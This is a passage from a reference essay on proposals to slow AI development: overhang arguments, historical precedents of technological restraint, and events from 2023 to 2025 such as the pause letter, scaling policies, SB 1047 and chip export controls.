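Her more detailed model favors caution more, because one side's safety work also protects the other. In her example, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities, and would spoil a good outcome 5 percent of the time. A player who does only safety work is certain to lose the race, but gives the rival half the protection that full safety work would. Roughly, giving up an even chance of winning adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a spoiled outcome, while halving the rival's chance of doom removes 3.5 points, so the player should give up the race. The result depends on the rival using the safety work.

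A surgical pause avoids some of this problem, because the leading developer pauses for no longer than its lead. In Alexander's example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can pause for almost two years. But the American lead has averaged only about seven months, so such a pause would be short, and nobody would know exactly when to begin or end it.

### Overhang, and when it fails

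Shah also objected that delay would create an overhang. A misaligned AI that arrived later would have more computing power and better algorithms available, which would make it easier for it to take over. Belrose worried more about how fast AI would advance after a pause. If performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, better hardware alone would make AI 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers would have less time to find the faults in one model before they built the next.

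As an example, suppose that the compute in the largest training runs doubles every year, in line with the supply of chips, and that governments freeze the size of these runs for three years. The size of the jump afterwards depends on what happens to the chips:

| Chip supply during the pause | Largest possible run at the end | Growth released at once | Delay that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
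| Doubles every year, as before | 8× | 3 years' worth | none |
| Doubles every two years | 2.8× | 1.5 years' worth | 1.5 years |
| Doesn't grow | 1× | none | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) explains that a limit on training leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it. A cap that rises gradually fails the first condition. Developers may be unable to catch up even if they have the chips, because they learn from each training run how to do a bigger one. Other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, don't create this kind of overhang.

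*Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would make chips less profitable, so companies would invest less in designing and producing them, and fewer people would enter the field. One commenter disagreed. He expected three years of new chips to bring a 64-fold improvement, better algorithms another 64-fold and higher spending eightfold, or about 32,000-fold in all. His estimate assumes that a pause would not change how investors, researchers and chip makers behave.

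But a narrow limit might change their behaviour very little. Other commenters pointed out that if governments capped only the largest training runs, people would go on buying chips to run existing models. By 2026, developers had also committed to long contracts for computing power, so chips would probably keep arriving through a short pause. A long pause would leave more time for orders to fall.

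*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pause that works by restricting access to compute. Such a pause would avoid a compute overhang if it also cut chip production, but not if the chips sat in locked data centres until the pause ended.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of other technologies. The nearest he found was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the war. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, without quite reaching its old trend, and then stalled again. Heninger concluded that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or slower, because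 governments tend to extend temporary bans, and investors and talented people go elsewhere.

A reader commenting on Heninger's search suggested the American navy as an example, since it built few ships under the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and then an enormous number. Heninger replied that the tonnage figures were unreliable and that navies grow mainly because of the international situation. The reader's better point was that the world has hardly ever paused an important technology, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence that AI wouldn't catch up.

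Some people drew the opposite lesson from the overhang argument and wanted to bring out the abilities of existing models early to avoid surprises later. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that avoiding the method would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make later progress faster. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that progress speeds up further progress, so a small acceleration now could make the first lethal AI arrive much sooner. If every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did, these small accelerations would add up.

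### Whether safety research needs better models

Belrose first argued that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general model to study, and she thought their theories from that period were useless or even misleading. A pause would leave them with GPT-4, which she thought was already aligned about as well as anyone could wish. She also doubted that alignment research could flourish while capability research was paused, because she saw the two as almost inseparable.

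The years before 2020 are weak evidence of how a pause in 2023 would have gone. Few people worked on alignment then, and they had nothing like GPT-4. In a 2023 pause, many more researchers would have had a model to study that they barely understood. A commenter on *evhub's Shortform* later estimated an under 50 percent chance that Anthropic had to push the frontier to do alignment research. Still, researchers cannot observe a failure in weaker models if it appears only in stronger ones.

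How much this matters depends on the two rates of progress. In the invented example from the first part of this reference, AI becomes dangerous at 30 points of capability unless safety has also reached 30. Both start at zero, so

safety when capability reaches 30 = 30 × safety's yearly gain ÷ capability's yearly gain

| Slowdown | Capability, per year | Safety, per year | Years until capability reaches 30 | Safety by then |
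| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Capability halved, safety untouched | 5 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Capability halved, safety slowed by a quarter | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 |
| Both halved | 5 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

For a slowdown that halves capability research to succeed here, safety research has to keep at least five-sixths of its speed.

Now suppose Belrose is right that better models make for better safety research. Safety gains only 4 points a year while capability is below 20, and 10 points a year after that. Without a pause, safety still reaches 18. A one-year pause changes this as follows:

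| One-year pause | Safety when capability reaches 30 |
| --- | --- |
| At the start, and capability then grows at its old speed | 22 |
| At the start, and capability then catches up completely | 16 |
| Just before capability reaches 30 | 28 |

An early pause does harm if developers later catch up completely, because they rush through the period when safety research is most productive. It helps if they resume at the old speed. In this example, the pause has no net effect if capability grows about 29 percent faster after it than before. So the claim that safety work needs capable models doesn't by itself rule out an early pause, and is mostly a reason to prefer a late one. A late pause is also risky, because a developer that misjudges the moment may build the dangerous system before pausing.

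### Making enemies of AI researchers

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expected that trying to slow AI through regulation would fail, because everyone likes science that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make AI researchers see people worried about safety as enemies or Luddites. Others told Grace that such an attempt would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill mattered for safety.

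Grace answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either. The median researcher in a survey she cites gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. She also objected to calling caution a betrayal, because nobody has a right to endanger everyone else. She argued that alignment researchers who feared companies would punish them for speaking up should say so, and that many people outside the field could ask for a slowdown without risking friendships.

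Later events support her view of researchers' attitudes. In 2026, employees of the companies that a slowdown would restrain signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But the models they worked on were far more capable by then, so their signatures don't show how their colleagues would have reacted to a campaign in 2022.

### Clumsy or captured regulation

Belrose predicted that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, and that governments would badly slow safety research by requiring government approval for it in case it advanced capabilities. Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few big, supposedly safer companies.

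Grace thought ignorant regulators would do well enough if the aim was only to slow things down, since they slow many activities by accident. Alexander similarly observed that overcautious regulators usually prevent bad things along with good ones. San Francisco, for example, has few bad new houses because it rarely approves new housing.

This is a good reply to the worry that clumsy rules would have no effect, but it doesn't help if the aim is to slow capabilities relative to safety, because a rule that obstructs everything may slow both equally. Regulatory capture is a separate problem, since a large company that helped write the rules might be happy to see its smaller competitors slow down while it carried on.

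Rules might also last too long. Matthew Barnett warned in the debate that temporary bans sometimes become permanent, and Belrose feared that enforcing a worldwide pause would require a global tyranny. Alexander thought a treaty was more likely to fail. He preferred short, carefully timed pauses because he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but the chance of death or social collapse within a century without AI at over 50 percent. Grace found it hard to believe that a halt to AI research would never end.

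### Speeding up protective uses instead

A government could also leave most AI research alone and change the order in which abilities arrive. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues against putting all frontier development under one international project, because this would hold back the most helpful abilities as well as the most dangerous.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers automated AI research the most worrying ability because it could make all other progress extremely fast. Only the international project could do training runs above a certain size that aimed to automate AI research, chip design or work on another potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered diseases. Companies could train other large models, either with permission and supervision or under a law that forbade only the dangerous abilities. Few companies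 can afford such runs, so inspectors could watch each one closely, test models during training, or even work inside the companies. Forethought argues that the law wouldn't need a perfect definition of what it forbids, just as the law against financial fraud doesn't need one.

Meanwhile governments would pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for instance by forecasting, analysing policies or finding treaties that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that meets some standard. Some of these tools would benefit a country even when a rival uses them, since both countries gain if both can find a good treaty. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use most of what AI offers.

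Forethought acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, or that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. A reader also doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI that does AI research from other AI. The rules would restrict the industry's most profitable product, because programmers account for most business spending on AI and a model that writes excellent software can do much of the work of building its successor. Forethought expects companies to make large profits from models that can't do AI research, but judging by current sales, they would have to give up or weaken what their customers mostly buy.

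Funding the helpful tools is much easier because it requires neither a treaty nor a definition of what to forbid. But better forecasts would make the world safer only if people acted on them.

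## Past technologies that were held back, and whether AI resembles them

People on both sides of this argument appeal to history. *Efficacy of AI activism* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wrote in *The Coming Wave* that some societies had managed to say no to a powerful technology for a while, but that in the long run "none of it worked". The paper disputes his conclusion.

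In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas described a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. His list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks more narrowly for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

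### Genetic research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in human intestines. The virus could make human cells in a laboratory dish cancerous. Microbiologists heard of the plan in 1971 and urged Berg to drop it, which he did early the next year (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many researchers in the field had trained in biochemistry and didn't know the usual precautions against infecting themselves.

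By 1973, other researchers had found an enzyme that cut DNA into pieces that easily rejoined, which made the technique much easier. In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions suited to the danger, such as using specially weakened bacteria. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years because no harm had appeared.

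The halt lasted about seven months, and nobody seems to have broken it. In 1977, though, a team in San Francisco broke the later rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before the government had approved it. The team was trying to copy the gene for insulin, which several groups hoped to manufacture. In 1974 there had been nothing to sell, and the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the new techniques still had no practical application. AI was closer to that position in the early 2010s, when universities did much of the research, and *Efficacy of AI activism* suggests that protests might have worked best then.

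Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people. Some infertile couples and a few doctors wanted it, but donated eggs and sperm were a safer alternative, and many animal clones died before or soon after birth. A few groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced good evidence.

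Heritable gene editing changes a child's DNA in ways the child's descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. Grace points out that hardly any country pursues heritable gene editing, even though it might make its people more competitive and no explicit agreement prevents it. But edited children take decades to grow up, so a government that wants a quick advantage gains little.

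A taboo among scientists can also end quickly. Few researchers studied geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal took up the subject. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

### Nuclear power

Electricity companies wanted nuclear power, and until about 1970 plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Then public opposition and safety rules slowed construction. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so restrictions on using the technology also held back its development. Regulators had little reason to relent, because people would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for approving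 a plant that ran well.

Accidents strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, and shut the last of them in April 2023 despite high energy prices. German energy companies had expected about €73 billion in extra profit from a 2010 law extending the life of their plants, according to *Efficacy of AI activism*. Some of them sued, but none could keep a plant running in secret. Italy and Germany could burn coal and gas or import electricity instead. France kept its plants and still gets most of its electricity from them.

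AI Impacts is very uncertain whether limits on using AI would slow its development in the same way, since a developer can keep improving a model it hasn't released.

### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned them. Some military planners had wanted such weapons as a cheap way to kill or disable many people, but the United States could do without them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

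The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Peterson reports that fears of recombinant DNA leading to new weapons had been fading in the early 1970s because the two superpowers were making progress on a ban. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

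The treaty had no inspections, and vaccine research gave the Soviet programme a convenient cover. For almost twenty years, the most determined cheater was far ahead of everyone who had stopped, which makes this case the best historical support for the fear that restraint gives the lead to the least scrupulous. The other countries could tolerate the Soviet lead because they didn't need the same weapons to stay secure. If a secret AI project produced superintelligence, they might have no comparable way to protect themselves.

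### Ozone and modified crops

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, filled aerosol cans and helped make foam. A few large chemical companies, including DuPont, produced most of them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the danger, and American regulators began banning CFCs in aerosols a few years later. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. They tightened the agreement in 1990.

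According to *Efficacy of AI activism*, DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, partly because a worldwide rule would create a profitable market for the substitutes it was preparing to sell. The United States also had good reason to act alone, since it stood to gain about $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Smugglers traded in CFCs during the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. The emissions soon fell again after scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air, a method that cannot detect improvements in AI training.

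Genetically modified crops had no comparable disaster. Biotechnology companies such as Monsanto expected large profits from them, and in the United States the industry spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. In Europe, public opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep contributed to the change, though neither involved modified crops. From 1999, European governments approved no new ones for several years. Europe still grows only one modified crop, on about 100,000 hectares, while the United States grows modified crops on more than 70 million hectares.

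European farmers could keep planting ordinary seed, and Europe imports genetically modified crops grown elsewhere, so there has been little reason to break the restrictions on growing them. The restrictions kept the crops out of most European fields for over a quarter of a century, but companies kept developing them for other markets.

### Older examples

When the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued for stopping AGI research, he cited China, which gave up its great ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up most of its firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy found both precedents unconvincing because neither decision lasted. They also thought the more recent bans on CFCs and the insecticide DDT were poor precedents, because both chemicals had reasonable alternatives and AGI probably doesn't.

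A better reason to discount Japan's example is that the country had few dangerous neighbours for most of the time it restricted guns, whereas a country that gave up AI today would already have rivals. Japan's rulers could enforce peace at home, and they rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

### Where AI fits

This table gives a rough score for each technology around the time people tried to hold it back. The score for AI is for the most capable general models in late 2026.

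| Technology | Military value | Profit | Ease of detection | Producers | Substitutes | Visible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Possible | None yet | Low | Few laboratories | Safer experiments | None |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Low | Small | Low before a birth | Many potential clinics | Donors, embryo screening | Sick animal clones |
| Nuclear power | Indirect | Large | High | Few | Coal, gas | Major accidents |
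| Biological weapons | Uncertain | None | Low | Few states | Nuclear weapons | Little, and hidden |
| CFCs | Low | Large | High | Few large firms | Yes, within years | Ozone hole |
| Modified crops | Low | Large | High | Few large firms | Ordinary crops | None clear |
| AI | High | Very large | High for data centres, low for methods | Few leaders, many followers | Partial at best | Some, but no catastrophe |

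None of the other technologies combined large profits with high military value. Some countries have given up militarily valuable technology. Sweden, for example, was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but abandoned its programme in 1968, partly because of the cost and the risk that a small arsenal would draw it into a war. But the leading AI developers would be giving up a chance to be first, which Sweden never had because larger powers already had nuclear weapons.

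The profit column also doesn't show who would get the money. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, but no company could easily charge for a cooler planet, whereas AI developers can charge their customers directly. AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who would gain.

Experts would disagree about several of AI's scores. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about computing power. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that frontier developers need a great deal of it and depend on a very specific supply chain, but that limits on research into algorithms would be difficult to verify. A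 regulator might therefore find a large training run about as easily as a nuclear plant, but a small team with a new method might be about as hard to find as a hidden germ laboratory.

Whether advanced AI has a good substitute depends on what narrower systems could do. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. If such tools provided most of the benefits, AI would be more like CFCs, which had good substitutes, and developers might support a ban on the more general systems if it helped them sell the tools. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more of the benefits than the proposal's supporters hope.

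Opinions differ most about harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies, which would make its danger much closer to that of earlier technologies. People who expect AI to escape human control think its worst harm would be far greater than that of any other technology in the table. They also have less reason to expect a useful warning. One reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* observed that people used CFCs and nuclear weapons before deciding to limit them, but that it might be too late to limit AGI once it is in use.

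If a single AI could endanger the whole world, the same amount of restraint would also achieve less than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste. AI Impacts warns that rules as successful as those on nuclear power might still be inadequate for AI. Such rules could delay the first dangerous system without preventing it.

### The technologies nobody built

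People remember the failures of restraint better than the successes. Most people know about the hydrogen bomb, but few have heard that the physicist Edward Teller proposed one about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and that nobody built it. Governments started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Once a project is abandoned, people may also assume it could never have worked. Protest campaigns that win quickly also get less attention than those that fail for years, according to another reader of *Efficacy of AI activism*.

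But people who collect examples of restraint can make the opposite mistake and count technologies that failed for other reasons. *Efficacy of AI activism* cites electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Poor batteries may explain much more of the loss. Some delays don't involve caution. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould kill bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay is good evidence that demand alone doesn't make progress fast, but it doesn't show that a government could slow progress on purpose.

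Even a perfect list of successes wouldn't show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted the attempts. If all of Maas's 160 candidates were genuine, they would represent an 80 percent success rate out of 200 attempts, but only 8 percent out of 2,000.

### Slowing and giving up

These cases are strong evidence that profitable technologies don't always advance at full speed. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops lost decades of growth in some countries while other countries carried on. The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed research by only months, but scientists used that time to agree on safer ways of working.

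Past cases give much weaker support to the idea that a technology can be abandoned permanently. CFCs come closest, but they had good substitutes. Human cloning is still off limits after nearly thirty years, but few people want it. The ban on biological weapons has lasted longer, though with one enormous violation. None of these cases suggests that governments could make companies and armies give up general AI for good.

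The success of a slowdown depends largely on whether countries that ignore it can get ahead. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading. Countries that copy well may still be poor at inventing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but Heninger notes that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. One reader of the piece objected that AI pays off much sooner than nuclear power, which would make politicians less willing to restrict it. China's AI developers are only months behind American ones, so an American slowdown would have to be slight or brief, or include China. Otherwise it would leave China free to get ahead, just as Europe's rules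 on genetically modified crops left other countries free to develop them.

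## 2023 to 2025: calls for a pause, and what happened to the pace

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first call to slow AI that reached a mass audience. Dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The pause letter

More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. It proposed that developers use the six-month pause to agree on shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Developers could still improve their existing systems. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if developers didn't adopt it quickly.

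No leading developer paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", but it was still extending GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. IndustryWeek reported that Musk founded an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, a few weeks before he signed the letter calling for a pause. X.AI released Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times the outside estimates of around 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

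A year after the institute's appeal, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) concluded that the companies hadn't paused and "if anything they have sped up". But corporate investment in AI, including takeovers, fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It only passed the 2022 level in 2025, when it reached $582 billion. Spending on data centres, however, grew throughout. Capital spending by five of the largest technology companies has risen 70 percent a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars*.

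The letter had no means of enforcing a pause. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed a moratorium and saw no realistic way to carry one out without governments. Kahn also noted that the letter didn't define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested limiting the compute used in a training run. But no government was tracking large training runs, and the letter proposed setting up such tracking during the pause.

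The length of the proposed pause was also a problem. The institute argued that other countries couldn't catch up in six months, but admitted that the governance work would take longer. A pause long enough to finish that work would have revived the concern about other countries catching up. No one knew how to show that a system was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard the letter set. Amodei later argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI.

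Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down. By that standard the letter did well. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) credits it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, although the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman thought it had damaged its authors' credibility with developers. Within a year of the letter, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had promised to cooperate on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run, and ChatGPT's success would probably have prompted some of them anyway.

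### The case for acceleration

An opposing movement, effective accelerationism, had formed online in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon argues that life and civilisation grow by capturing more and more energy, that intelligence and free markets help them do so, and that people should speed this process up. Even if he is right about this tendency, it doesn't follow that people should want the result.

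The investor Marc Andreessen made a more conventional case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that technology and markets have made people richer and healthier, so slowing AI will cause deaths that it could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He made the medical argument against delay without weighing the risk of extinction, because he considers the idea that AI would decide to kill everyone a basic mistake.

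Accelerationists also feared that licences and limits would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Some people who worry about AI share this fear. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up mainly the technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about this approach because some weapons, particularly biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

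The accelerationist movement soon had allies in government. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, backed Trump in July 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to keep states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The next month, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. It is hard to tell how much of Trump's policy came from accelerationists and how much from rivalry with China, which pushed policy in the same direction.

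### Promises to stop at a threshold

Some developers promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of danger levels and committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

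A policy that requires safeguards before release slows a developer only when the safeguards are late. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it put work into stricter protections and released the model without a pause.

Each company also chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, openly acknowledging that competition can weaken such commitments. Aguirre compared the companies' approach to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff.

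### California's SB 1047

California nearly turned such promises into law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Musk and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it.

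The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

He had a point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so the bill as written might not have covered it. The estimate is speculative, and a state agency could have changed the threshold starting in 2027. Still, the bill would have slowed research very little, except at a developer that had built something too dangerous to release. Newsom later signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

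### Calls for a halt in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for far more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone. They want a treaty that puts any group of more than eight of 2024's top chips under international supervision and bans publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

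This would have slowed almost everything, including university projects and any safety research that needs large models. It would also have limited hardware and methods, whereas the pause letter and SB 1047 dealt only with the largest models. Such an agreement would need far more trust and inspection than existed in 2025.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute, suggest first building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to monitor AI chips and stop frontier work if governments decide to. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone might still want this as insurance, but Barnett and Scher expect it to be needed. They say a halt might have to last for decades, and concede that it would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits.

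In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute has since counted over 134,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People this different can agree more easily on banning superintelligence than on banning the research that leads to it. Taken literally, the statement would have stopped nothing in 2025, since any developer could have said that its next model wasn't superintelligence.

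### Chip controls and DeepSeek

American chip controls, which were meant to hold back China's military, were legally binding but had a large gap. The rules of October 2022 covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

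DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections between chips, used less precise arithmetic, and designed the model to use only about a twentieth of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the price of the chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

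The measurements give only modest support to the conclusion, which many people drew, that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to find better methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests into one score. R1 scores 139.3, between OpenAI's first reasoning model from four months earlier (135.2) and the full version from December 2024 (142.3).

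DeepSeek's V3.2 model of December 2025 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, with about an eighth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. But methods improve across the whole field, and if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, nine months of ordinary progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of between five and six. The rest of DeepSeek's advantage is well within the uncertainty of these estimates. DeepSeek could also learn from models that others had already built.

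Scarce compute gives researchers a reason to economise, but it also leaves them less for experiments. Under the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, researchers who lose half their compute have to get about 76 percent more done just to maintain their previous pace.

DeepSeek treated the shortage as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to a lack of training compute. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

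The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody knows by how much. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, but they might have trailed even without the controls.

The export controls probably didn't slow AI in general. American companies set the pace, and while chips were scarce, they could buy those that Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell to China. DeepSeek also published its methods, so developers with many more chips could use them.

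### Shortages and delayed products

In 2023, buyers waited months for Nvidia's best chips. In February 2025, OpenAI was so short of chips that it released GPT-4.5 first to its highest-paying subscribers, and others waited about a week. Electricity also became a problem. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

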